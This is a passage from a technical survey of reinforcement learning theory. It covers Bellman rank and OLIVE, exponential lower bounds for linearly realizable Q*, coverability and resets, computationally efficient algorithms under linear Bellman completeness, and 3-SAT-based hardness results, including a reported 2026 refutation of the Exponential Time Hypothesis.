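Since Q* is never eliminated, f is optimistic at the start of each episode, up to sampling noise. By the regret inequality of the previous section, the loss of π_f is at most the sum of the errors 𝓔_h(π_f, f). These errors are small when the algorithm stops, so π_f is then nearly optimal. The argument does not require F to be closed under Bellman backups.

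Jiang and colleagues require even less than realizability. They call a function valid if its average Bellman errors are zero under the greedy policies of all functions in F, and OLIVE competes with the best policy that any valid function induces. A valid function can mispredict the values of actions that its greedy policy does not take. If one action always gives reward 0 and another gives reward 1, a function that predicts 0 for both is valid if its greedy policy breaks ties in favour of the first. When F contains Q*, optimism prevents OLIVE from selecting such a function.

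### Bellman rank

The number of rounds still needs a bound. For each step h, put the average errors into a matrix with a row for each greedy policy π_f′ and a column for each function f. The Bellman rank M is an upper bound on the rank of these H matrices. A rank of at most M means that there are vectors x(f′) and w(f) with M entries such that

𝓔_h(π_f′, f) = ⟨x(f′), w(f)⟩.

Jamieson, in *Bellman Rank*, describes x(f′) as a signature of the policy and w(f) as a signature of the function.

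Suppose the learner can measure the errors exactly. A round at step h with policy π_f leaves only functions g whose signatures w(g) are orthogonal to x(f). If a later round tests g at the same step, w(g) is orthogonal to all the earlier policy signatures, but ⟨x(g), w(g)⟩ is not zero, so x(g) cannot be a linear combination of those earlier signatures. At most M vectors with M entries can be linearly independent, which limits OLIVE to M rounds per step and MH rounds in total, however many functions F contains. With sampling noise, Jiang and colleagues replace linear independence with a volume argument, which adds logarithmic factors.

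If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, each round takes of order H²·M·|A|·log(|F|/δ)/ε² episodes. Multiplying by the number of rounds gives the sample complexity, up to further logarithms:

M² · H³ · |A| · log(|F|/δ) / ε².

In the grid example with a hundred cells and four moves, M is at most 100. With H = 10, a million candidate functions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 55 billion episodes. GOLF's bound for the same problem was 55 million, so the upper bound without closure is larger by a factor of MH = 1,000.

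Low-rank MDPs show where a small Bellman rank can come from. The probability that π reaches state s at step h is ⟨E_π[φ*(s_{h−1},a_{h−1})], μ(s)⟩, by the definition of a low-rank MDP. Let e_f(s) be the Bellman error of f at s for its own greedy action. Then

𝓔_h(π, f) = ⟨ E_π[φ*(s_{h−1},a_{h−1})], Σ_s μ(s)·e_f(s) ⟩.

The first vector depends only on the policy and the second only on the function, and each has d entries. The Bellman rank is therefore at most d, whether or not the function class is closed. A similar argument bounds it by the number of states in a small environment, or by the number of hidden states when each observation reveals the hidden state. Jin and colleagues later extended OLIVE's guarantee to problems with a low Bellman eluder dimension. OLIVE still does not need closure in this setting, but its sample complexity is worse than GOLF's.

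For a class that is linear in d known features φ, closure implies a Bellman rank of at most d. The Bellman error f − T f is then linear in φ, so its average over the states and actions that a policy visits is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors. (This uses a variant of the Bellman rank in which the policy also chooses the action at step h, which removes the factor |A|.) If the class contains Q* but is not closed, T f can be almost any function, and this bound no longer holds.

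### Exponential lower bounds for linear Q*

For several years it was an open problem whether a learner could succeed knowing only that Q* is linear in d given features. The obvious method is backward regression. Brantley and Kakade, in *RL with Linear Features*, trace its difficulty to projecting a backup onto a class that is not closed, which enlarges the error and also caused the divergence in the two-state environment. Even for least squares on well-chosen state-action pairs, the largest error can grow by a factor of order √d at each step.

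Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that backward regression finds an ε-optimal policy from about H⁵·d^(H+1)/ε² simulator queries. The exponent is what one would expect from an error that grows by √d at each of H steps. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth altogether. Even with a simulator that accepts any state-action pair, the number of queries in the worst case is at least of order

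min{ e^(c·d), 2^H }

for some constant c > 0. With discounting, the bound is e^(c·d).

Their construction uses the fact that a d-dimensional space contains exponentially many almost orthogonal unit vectors. These vectors are the features of the actions, and the weight vector of Q* equals the feature vector of one secret action. Near the start of the episode, the secret action is clearly better than the others, but the learner would have to find it among exponentially many. At the last step, the differences in value are exponentially small, so sampling rewards there reveals almost nothing.

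Transitions in this construction are deterministic and only the final rewards are random, so the double-sampling problem does not arise. GOLF with the naive squared loss would solve these environments if their coverability were small, so their coverability must be exponentially large. The rewards must also be random, because when both rewards and transitions are deterministic, an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy makes at most d suboptimal choices over any number of episodes.

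An exponential lower bound does not require a huge action set. In a follow-up, Weisz, Szepesvári and György proved one with only on the order of min{d^(1/4), H^(1/2)} actions.

### A constant gap, and a graph that leaks

The exponentially small differences at the last step suggest a remedy, which is to assume a constant value gap. Approximate values are then enough to identify the best action exactly. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, showed that this works with a simulator but not in online learning:

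| | With a simulator | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Q*, no gap | exponential | exponential |
| Linear Q*, constant gap | polynomial | exponential |

Their theorem states that some environment with a constant gap requires 2^(c·min{d,H}) episodes to find a policy within 0.05 of optimal, even if the algorithm is allowed to fail with probability up to 0.9.

The environment is a "leaking complete graph". It has m states, m actions with the same labels, and a terminal state, where m is about e^(d/288). Each label i has a unit vector v_i, and the inner product of any two different vectors is at most 1/6 in absolute value. One label, a*, is secret. Write

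c_ij = ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ + 1/3,

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2 for different labels. An episode starts in a random state. Before the last step, the actions in a state i other than a* do the following:

| Action in state i | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the secret action a* | c_ia* | terminal |
| the state's own action i | 1/8 | terminal |
| any other action j | −c_ij/3 | j with probability c_ij, otherwise terminal |

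The best choice is to take a* at once, so state i has an optimal value of c_ia*. For an ordinary action j, adding the reward and the expected value of the next state gives

Q*(i,j) = −c_ij/3 + c_ij · c_ja* = c_ij · ⟨v_j, v_a*⟩.

This is linear in the feature vector c_ij·v_j, with weights v_a*. The same formula gives c_ia* for the secret action, because v_a* has length 1. One extra feature handles the own actions and the terminal state. Q* is therefore linear, and the learner can know all the features without knowing a*.

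The gap between the best action and every other action is also at least a constant, 1/24, because the secret action is worth at least 1/6, the state's own action is worth 1/8, and every other action is worth at most ½ · 1/6 = 1/12.

Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of every action except the secret action a* are the same whichever label is secret. The learner can find a* by trying it, but there are exponentially many actions to try. It can also learn about a* by reaching the last step outside the terminal state, because the rewards of ordinary actions there are c_ij·⟨v_j, v_a*⟩, which depends on a*. But the chance of avoiding the terminal state is at most ½ at each step, so with H = 30, fewer than two episodes in a billion get that far on average. The number of actions, m, has a small constant in its exponent and reaches a billion only when d is about 6,000.

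The linear class cannot be closed under the Bellman operator in all of these environments. If it were, ELEANOR would solve them in polynomially many episodes, because its guarantee does not depend on the number of actions.

With a simulator, the learner can start at the last step, sampling rewards at a few well-chosen state-action pairs to estimate the weights of Q*_H. Once every estimated value is off by less than half the gap, the greedy action is exactly optimal in every state. For step H−1, the learner again queries well-chosen pairs, then follows these optimal actions to the end of the episode. The total reward is then an unbiased sample of Q*_{H−1}, so the estimation error from the last step does not affect this regression. Repeating this for all H steps takes polynomially many samples. An online learner would first have to reach the informative states at the last step, which the leaking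 graph makes exponentially unlikely.

A learner that could return to states it had already visited could solve the graph. From any non-terminal state, an ordinary action avoids the terminal state with probability at least 1/6, so the learner would need at most six attempts per step on average. At the last step, it could try d suitable actions from the same state and solve for v_a*.

Wang and colleagues also give two conditions under which a gap does help online. One limits the variance of the optimal values along an episode. The other, hypercontractivity, restricts how heavy the tails of the feature distribution can be. Both conditions implicitly restrict the transitions.

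### When every policy has a linear value function

All-policy realizability makes the linear problem tractable. With a simulator, the learner can repeatedly evaluate its policy by regression and improve it, without having to represent backups of arbitrary functions. According to earlier results summarized by Weisz and colleagues, if the linear class represents every Q^π up to an error η, polynomially many queries are enough to get within order √d·η of optimal, but getting within order η can take exponentially many.

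The online case is harder because the learner cannot choose where to start. Weisz, György and Szepesvári solved it in 2023 by skipping low-stakes states, an idea that the trajectory-based batch methods later adopted. Their algorithm learns which states to skip while exploring and needs polynomially many episodes, but it is not computationally efficient. In 2024 Mhammedi gave an algorithm that needs polynomially many episodes and calls to a classification routine. The routine runs efficiently when the number of features is fixed.

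### Coverability without closure

The lower bounds for linear Q* do not rule out efficient learning when coverability is small. In the leaking graph, each of the m starting states has probability 1/m and allows m actions, so the highest probabilities of visiting each state-action pair at the first step already add up to m, and coverability is exponentially large. If coverability is small and F contains Q*, can an online learner succeed with a number of episodes polynomial in C_cov, log|F|, |A|, H and 1/ε?

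Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) conjecture in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that it cannot, by analogy with the batch lower bound of Foster and colleagues. Li's essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls this one of the most fundamental problems in reinforcement learning theory.

Both assumptions hold in a natural family of environments called exogenous block MDPs. For example, a robot moves among a small number of positions, and its camera also records background traffic that it cannot influence. The traffic may be complicated and correlated over time, but its distribution is the same under every policy. The probability of visiting any combination of position, action and traffic is therefore at most the probability of that traffic, so coverability is at most the number of positions times the number of actions. Bellman rank and Bellman eluder dimension can still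 be arbitrarily large.

The learner has a set Φ of decoders, which are candidate rules for reading the robot's position from an image. F contains every function that applies one decoder from Φ and then assigns a value to each position and action. If one of the decoders is correct, F contains Q*. But F is generally not closed, for the same reason as in the clock example. A wrong decoder may respond to the traffic, and the backup of a function that uses it then depends on whatever predicts the traffic one step later.

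OLIVE avoids closure and relies on average Bellman errors, but Mhammedi and colleagues note that Xie and colleagues had already shown these errors to be insufficient under coverability. In a small example of the difficulty, each episode begins with a random 30-bit string and a choice between two actions. The next state records the string and the action, and the only action available there ends the episode with a reward.

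Every nonempty set of bit positions defines a rule that selects the first action if the number of ones in those positions is odd and the second if it is even. The reward is ¾ for following one secret rule and ¼ for breaking it. F contains Q* and, for every other rule, a wrong function that predicts 1 for following that rule and 0 for breaking it.

Any two different rules agree on exactly half the strings, so a policy that follows a wrong rule earns ½ on average. In the data from this policy, the predictions of every other wrong function also average ½, so their average Bellman errors are zero. Only the function the policy came from has a nonzero error, because it predicted 1. Wrong functions predict 1 and Q* predicts only ¾, so OLIVE picks a wrong function as long as any remain. Each round eliminates only the function it tried. OLIVE therefore needs over a billion rounds to eliminate the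 wrong functions, even though log|F| is 20.8 and coverability is 2.

A test of squared errors would eliminate all the wrong functions at once. Each wrong function is off by ¼ on half the strings and by ¾ on the other half, so its mean squared error is 5/16 under any policy. This particular F is closed, so GOLF can run the test and solve the problem quickly. In general, a learner without closure needs some other way to detect errors that cancel on average.

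### Resets and density ratios

If the learner can return to states it has already visited, it can estimate squared Bellman errors directly. SimGolf, by Mhammedi and colleagues, works like GOLF, but after each episode it returns to every visited state-action pair and draws K more next states from it. For each candidate f, it averages the K labels r + max over a′ of f(s′,a′) to estimate the backup T f at that pair. It reuses the same draws for every candidate, and F only needs to contain Q*.

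Averaging divides the variance of the labels by K. SimGolf sets K in proportion to the number of rounds N, so the bias that remains, added up over all rounds, stays below the threshold of the confidence set. The rest of GOLF's analysis under coverability then applies. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the total number of episodes is at most of order

H⁵ · C_cov² · log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴,

up to logarithms. In the grid example with H = 10 and a million functions, losing at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward takes about 220 billion episodes by this formula, compared with GOLF's 55 million under closure. The policy that SimGolf outputs does not itself need resets. Applied to exogenous block MDPs, the result gives the first polynomial guarantee for the general case. Earlier online algorithms required the positions to change deterministically or the images to have a special structure.

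Like GOLF, SimGolf relies on an intractable search for the most optimistic function. A second algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues, Recursive Value Function Search (RVFS), avoids this search. For each step, RVFS keeps a small core set of state-action pairs and fits a value function by running the current policy from those pairs. It then checks whether the fitted values are still accurate in the states the new policy reaches. If a check fails, RVFS adds the state-action pair where it failed to the core set and fits again.

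RVFS needs stronger assumptions than SimGolf. One is pushforward coverability, which requires some distribution over states to have a small pushforward concentrability coefficient. The function class must also contain the state values of every policy or, if there is a value gap, only those of the optimal policy. Some practical evidence suggests that resets help with exploration. Go-Explore, which returns to earlier game states during training, beat the best online agents on Montezuma's Revenge by a wide margin.

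Density ratios let a learner avoid both closure and resets. In the example with bit strings, suppose the data contain both actions equally often. If the learner keeps only the transitions that follow a given rule and gives each a weight of two, the weighted data match the visits of that rule's policy. These weights are density ratios. With them, the learner can measure each wrong function's average error under that function's policy without running the policy, and every wrong function has an error of ½. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* proves that coverability and Q* realizability are enough online if the learner also has a class W that contains such ratios for pairs of policies. As in batch learning, a suitable W may be hard to supply, and the result does not settle what is possible with F alone.

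### What a lower bound would need

Li's essay explains why the conjecture is hard to prove. Suppose 𝓜 is a family of environments that defeats every online learner, F is the set of their optimal value functions and Π is the set of their optimal policies. Roughly, the sizes must satisfy

|𝓜| ≈ 2^(2^H), while |F| = |Π| ≈ 2^H.

log|𝓜| must be exponential because learners given a class of models containing the true environment are known to need only a number of episodes polynomial in C_cov and log|𝓜|. F has to be much smaller, since an exponential log|F| would make the lower bound uninteresting. But Π cannot be small, because the learner could then try every policy. With H = 30, there would be about a billion value functions and policies, and the number of environments would have over 300 million digits.

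Each existing construction fails to meet at least one requirement. The batch family of Foster and colleagues has very many environments per value function but only two value functions, so an online learner can try both greedy policies. The tree has 2^H policies but exponential coverability. The bit-string example has exponentially many policies and a coverability of 2, but only one environment per value function. The combination locks used in many lower bounds for policy classes have doubly exponentially many environments, but almost as many value functions.

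Because of SimGolf, any hard family must also become easy once the learner can return to visited states. Few known lower bounds separate online learning from learning with a simulator. The leaking graph does, but Li considers its construction specific to linear Q*. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari proved that low coverability is not enough when the learner has only a policy class, even with a simulator, so a proof of the conjecture has to use value functions directly.

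As of December 2026, the question still appears to be open, with no published proof in either direction by people or AI systems. A May 2026 paper by He and Zhou still assumes Bellman completeness alongside coverability. Li's negative answer for policy classes with μ-resets does not settle the question, and Li knew of no formal reduction between the two problems.

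## Computational cost under linear Bellman completeness

The online guarantees so far bound the number of episodes but not the computation between them. With a linear class, d = H = 10, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and ε = 0.1, ELEANOR needs about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Before each episode, it also has to choose 100 weights jointly, and trying ten values for each would mean checking 10^100 combinations. An efficient algorithm must keep both the number of episodes and the running time polynomial in d, H and 1/ε.

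Under linear Bellman completeness, the computational difficulty comes from exploration. The batch algorithm of Golowich and Moitra already runs in polynomial time. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, note that a learner with a simulator can run one least-squares regression per step. They also describe an efficient online algorithm by Zanette and co-authors, which assumes that for each direction in feature space, some policy reaches it. In the tabular case, this means that for each state, some policy reaches it with a probability that is not too small.

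### Why optimism is hard to compute

A two-step example from *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* shows what goes wrong without such an assumption. There is a single feature and there are no rewards. At the first step, the actions left and right both have feature 1. Left leads to state x, and right leads to y or z with equal probability. Each of these states has two actions:

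| State | Feature of one action | Feature of the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | −1 |
| y | 2 | 0 |
| z | −2 | 0 |

The backup of a weight w is max(w, −w) = |w| for left and ½·max(2w, 0) + ½·max(−2w, 0) = |w| for right, so the linear class is closed.

ELEANOR searches for the most optimistic weights that are consistent with the data. Suppose the learner has plenty of data from the first step and almost none from the second. ELEANOR's constraints then force θ₁ to be close to |θ₂| but leave θ₂ nearly free. The pairs (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy the constraints, but their midpoint (1, 0) does not. The set of allowed weights is therefore not convex, so the standard efficient methods for convex optimization don't apply. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for this search, although nonconvexity alone does not prove that it is intractable. GOLF and OLIVE have the same problem,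 even with linear classes.

LSVI-UCB avoids the joint search by adding a bonus at every state-action pair. With one feature, its bonus has the form b·|φ| for some b > 0, so the optimistic value of an action is wφ + b|φ|. The best value at x is |w| + b, which is also the backup for left. For right, the backup is

½·max(2w + 2b, 0) + ½·max(−2w + 2b, 0),

which equals |w| + b if |w| ≥ b, but 2b if |w| < b. In the second case left and right have different backups, although they share a feature, so no linear function can represent both. With w = 0 and b = 1, the regression has to fit the values 1 and 2 with a single number. The failure thus occurs when the bonus is larger than the estimated weight, which is typical early in learning.

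LSVI-UCB also caps its values at H, and capping can break closure by itself. Suppose instead that left has feature 1 and leads to a state whose actions have features ±1, while right has feature 2 and leads to a state whose actions have features ±2. The backup of w is |w| for left and 2|w| for right, which is linear in the features with weight |w|. If the learner caps values at 1, the backup of w = 1 becomes 1 for both actions, and no weight gives the same nonzero value to features 1 and 2.

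Without a cap, the bonuses compound from the last step back to the first. The regression at each step predicts a sum that includes all later bonuses, so larger later bonuses increase its error and require a larger bonus at that step. Even if each bonus only had to be twice the sum of the later ones, it would double on the first step back and triple on each step after that. With 30 steps, the first bonus would be about 46 trillion times the last.

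### Few actions

Golowich and Moitra keep the bonuses but build them only from functions with linear backups. Completeness guarantees that the function max over a of ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩ has a linear backup for every w, and so do averages, sums and differences of such functions. Their simplest bonus is an average over random weights:

F(s) = E_{w∼N(0,Σ)}[ max over a of ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩ ],

where Σ is large in the directions that the data cover poorly. In the example, if w has standard deviation σ, this bonus is 0.80σ at x, y and z alike, so left and right receive the same backup.

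In a state with only one action, F is zero however little data the learner has. This does no harm because the learner can't make a wrong choice there.

The bonus also needs a cap that preserves linear backups. Take a vector u in a poorly covered direction and a vector v in a well-covered one, and define

F_cap(s) = max over a of ⟨φ(s,a), u⟩ + max over a of ⟨φ(s,a), v⟩ − max over a of ⟨φ(s,a), u+v⟩.

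If the state has two actions whose features differ by Δ, this equals

½·( |⟨u,Δ⟩| + |⟨v,Δ⟩| − |⟨u,Δ⟩ + ⟨v,Δ⟩| ).

When the two inner products have opposite signs, the result is the smaller of their absolute values. For example, with ⟨u,Δ⟩ = 1,000 and ⟨v,Δ⟩ = −1, the result is ½·(1,000 + 1 − 999) = 1. The learner can therefore make u arbitrarily long without making the bonus large. When the signs agree, the result is zero, so the construction sums the results for all four combinations of ±u and ±v.

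With more actions, the directions that produce a sufficient bonus differ from state to state, but the backup is linear only if the learner fixes the distribution of u and v in advance. Golowich and Moitra draw both at random. In a state with |A| actions, the probability that both fall within a small distance ξ of suitable directions can be as low as about ξ^(2|A|), and the learner has to divide the bonus by this probability.

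The resulting algorithm, PSDP-UCB, is an optimistic version of Policy Search by Dynamic Programming. Working backwards from the last step, it runs its current policy for the later steps and regresses the total of later rewards and bonuses on the features. Its policies are greedy for linear functions, so by the derivative argument from batch learning these totals have linear expectations. The number of samples and the running time are both at most

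(H·d·|A|/ε)^O(|A|).

This is polynomial for any fixed number of actions, but the exponent is large. Up to constants and logarithms, Golowich and Moitra give the sample bound as

H·d² · ( H⁴·B³·d·√|A| / ε )^(12|A|+4),

where B limits the length of the weight vector of any linear function with values between −1 and 1. With two actions, d = H = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^175, compared with ELEANOR's 100 million. The result shows that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it doesn't provide a usable one. Golowich and Moitra themselves find the dependence on |A| unusual, and know of no other reinforcement learning problem where a natural method for two actions fails to extend to many.

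### Deterministic transitions

Wu and colleagues allow finitely or infinitely many actions but require deterministic transitions, though the start state and rewards may be random. They replace the bonus with random noise in the regression weights, an established technique that keeps every value function linear. The noise normally has to exceed the estimation error, so it compounds from step to step much as uncapped bonuses do.

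The learner can avoid this difficulty when transitions are deterministic. If it estimates rewards separately and uses regression only for the value of the next state, the regression labels contain no noise, and by completeness some linear function fits them exactly. The fitted function is correct for every feature vector in the span of those seen so far, so Wu and colleagues add noise to the value weights only in directions orthogonal to that span. For example, if every feature vector seen at some step is a multiple of (1, 0), they add noise only to the second weight.

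The noise still grows exponentially towards the start of the episode, but it can do little damage. As long as an episode stays within the spans, the noise has no effect on the values along its path. An episode that leaves a span adds a new dimension to it. Since each of the H spans has at most d dimensions, this can happen in at most dH episodes, or 100 episodes when d = H = 10. These episodes cost at most dH² in total. Over K episodes the regret is of order

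d²·H^(3/2)·√K + d^(5/2)·H^(5/2),

up to logarithms, and the √K arises only from learning the random rewards. Finding a policy within ε of optimal takes of order d⁴H³/ε² episodes, which is about a billion for the values above.

Approximate closure weakens this guarantee much more than it weakens ELEANOR's. With an inherent Bellman error of I, one of the extra terms in the bound on average loss is d^(3/2)·H^(3/2)·√I, while the corresponding term for ELEANOR is √d·H·I. If d = H = 10 and I is one in a million, the first term is about 1 and ELEANOR's is about 0.00003.

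Wu and colleagues constrain their regression so that the values do not exceed a given size at any state-action pair. They do not bound the length of the weight vectors, since that would rule out environments like the earlier one with features of 1 and 0.1. Their approach creates a separate constraint for every pair, which they handle with a random-walk method for convex problems. This method needs a subroutine that finds the pair with the largest ⟨φ(s,a), θ⟩ for a given θ. LSVI-UCB only has to search over the actions in one given state, which is much easier than searching over all states when the states are camera images.

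Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo removed this requirement in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*. Their algorithm uses unconstrained least squares and needs only to find the best action in a given state, which is trivial when the actions can be listed. It explores one step at a time to find policies that cover the relevant feature directions before it learns the rewards.

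Algorithms for other settings also build such sets of policies, but they usually treat hard-to-reach states as the end of the episode, which can break closure. In the example with x, y and z, if z ended the episode, the backup of w = −1 would be 1 for left and 0 for right. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo instead identify the subspace of reachable features exactly. To look for a new direction θ at step h, they set the reward at that step to ⟨φ(s,a), θ⟩ or its negative, and all earlier rewards to zero. Fitted Q-iteration solves this problem without error because neither the rewards nor the transitions are random. If the resulting policy often produces features outside the subspace found so far, the algorithm adds a dimension and repeats the search, with at most d additions per step.

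Because start states are random, the new features may differ from one episode to the next, but the span of a moderate sample usually contains the next draw. Among n+1 vectors in d dimensions, at most d can lie outside the span of the others, since any such vectors are linearly independent. If the vectors are independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to lie outside the span of the others, so the last lies outside the span of the first n with probability at most d/(n+1). With d = 10 and n = 999, this bound is 1 percent.

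Once it has covered the features, the algorithm estimates the weights of the immediate rewards and runs fitted Q-iteration on the estimates. Only the reward weights need a length bound, since the weights of the value functions never enter a noisy regression. The total computation is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε and does not depend on the number of actions. Estimating the rewards alone takes on the order of d⁵H³/ε² episodes, or ten billion for the values above, so the algorithm is computationally simpler than that of Wu and colleagues but has a larger sample bound. The guarantee also assumes exact closure.

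### Linear Q* without closure

If closure fails, random rewards can make the problem computationally intractable even with deterministic transitions and only two actions. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) assumed that both Q* and the optimal state values V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a) are linear in d known features. *Bilinear Classes* had shown that polynomially many samples are enough in this setting, but Kane and colleagues proved that no randomized algorithm can find a good policy in time polynomial in d unless NP = RP.

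NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a bounded chance of wrongly answering "no" and no chance of wrongly answering "yes". Almost all complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic problem, into an environment. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to v variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Kane and colleagues use formulas with at most one solution, w*. Each state is an assignment. The environment presents a clause that the assignment violates, and each of the three actions flips one variable in that clause. Since w* satisfies the clause, at least one flip brings the assignment closer to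 w*, so an optimal policy reaches w* by correcting one variable at a time.

Reaching w* gives a large reward, but running out of time gives a nonzero reward so rarely that a polynomial-time learner almost certainly sees only zeros. The optimal value is a low-degree polynomial in the number of wrong variables, so it is linear in products of a few variables. These products are the features, and the learner can compute them without knowing w*.

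An efficient learning algorithm could then be used to solve the formula. A computer can simulate the environment without knowing w* by checking clauses and reporting a reward of zero whenever time runs out. Any good policy the learner finds leads to the solution. A theorem by Valiant and Vazirani extends the conclusion from formulas with at most one solution to all of 3-SAT. Splitting each three-way choice into two binary choices reduces the number of actions to two.

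With deterministic transitions and random rewards, polynomial time is enough under linear Bellman completeness, but not when only Q* and V* are linear, unless NP = RP. This hardness depends on the noise in the rewards, because Wen and Van Roy's algorithm takes time of order only dH when both rewards and transitions are deterministic.

### The refuted hypothesis

The NP-based result rules out polynomial time but does not exclude running times only slightly longer than polynomial. To get stronger bounds, theorists used a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm decides 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv) with an error probability of at most 1/3. Under a version of this hypothesis, the 2022 paper also derived a lower bound of roughly d^(log d/log log d), which grows faster than any polynomial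 but slower than an exponential.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, then used the hypothesis to derive an exponential bound. They redesigned the environment so that a learner would need exponentially many episodes to get useful information from the final rewards. With three actions, the running time must then be at least about

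exp( min(d, H)^(1/4) ),

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A second bound, of about exp(√H), applies when d is at least H^(log H). It nearly matches the dependence on H of the best known algorithm, whose running time is about exp(min(d, √H)).

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gave a deterministic algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), which is less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. The algorithm was found by an internal Claude model and formalized in the proof language Lean. It contradicts the hypothesis even though it is deterministic, because a deterministic algorithm is a randomized algorithm that makes no random choices. OpenAI had announced its own refutation the day before.

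The reductions from 3-SAT to reinforcement learning remain correct. They show that a fast enough learning algorithm would solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, but a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT now exists, so the reductions no longer support the exponential and quasi-polynomial bounds. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) uses the same hypothesis, and any bound that depends on it is also unsupported. These bounds could still be true. If 3-SAT needed time 2^√v, for example, the 2023 reduction should still give a bound exponential in a smaller power of d and H.

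The result based on NP ≠ RP still holds, because a running time of 2^o(n) need not be polynomial. The refutation also does not provide a faster learning algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that a computer could store.

### Cases without an efficient algorithm

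Under linear completeness, the main open case has random transitions and many actions. No known algorithm for it runs in time polynomial in d, H, |A| and 1/ε without a further assumption, such as that some policy reaches every feature direction. Even with two actions, PSDP-UCB's guarantee becomes exponential if the weight vectors can grow exponentially with the horizon. The method of Wu and colleagues does not extend directly to random transitions, because random next states make the regression labels noisy, so the fitted values are no longer exact on the span of the data.

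For nonlinear function classes, even a single regression can be intractable, as Golowich and Moitra note for shallow neural networks. Wu and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for the general settings that include linear completeness as a special case, such as low Bellman rank or low Bellman eluder dimension.

The hardness result for linear Q* uses environments with deterministic transitions, where linear completeness already allows polynomial time, so it does not settle the main open case. Golowich and Moitra asked for either a better algorithm or a proof that none exists. In July 2026, Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo still described the general question as open.
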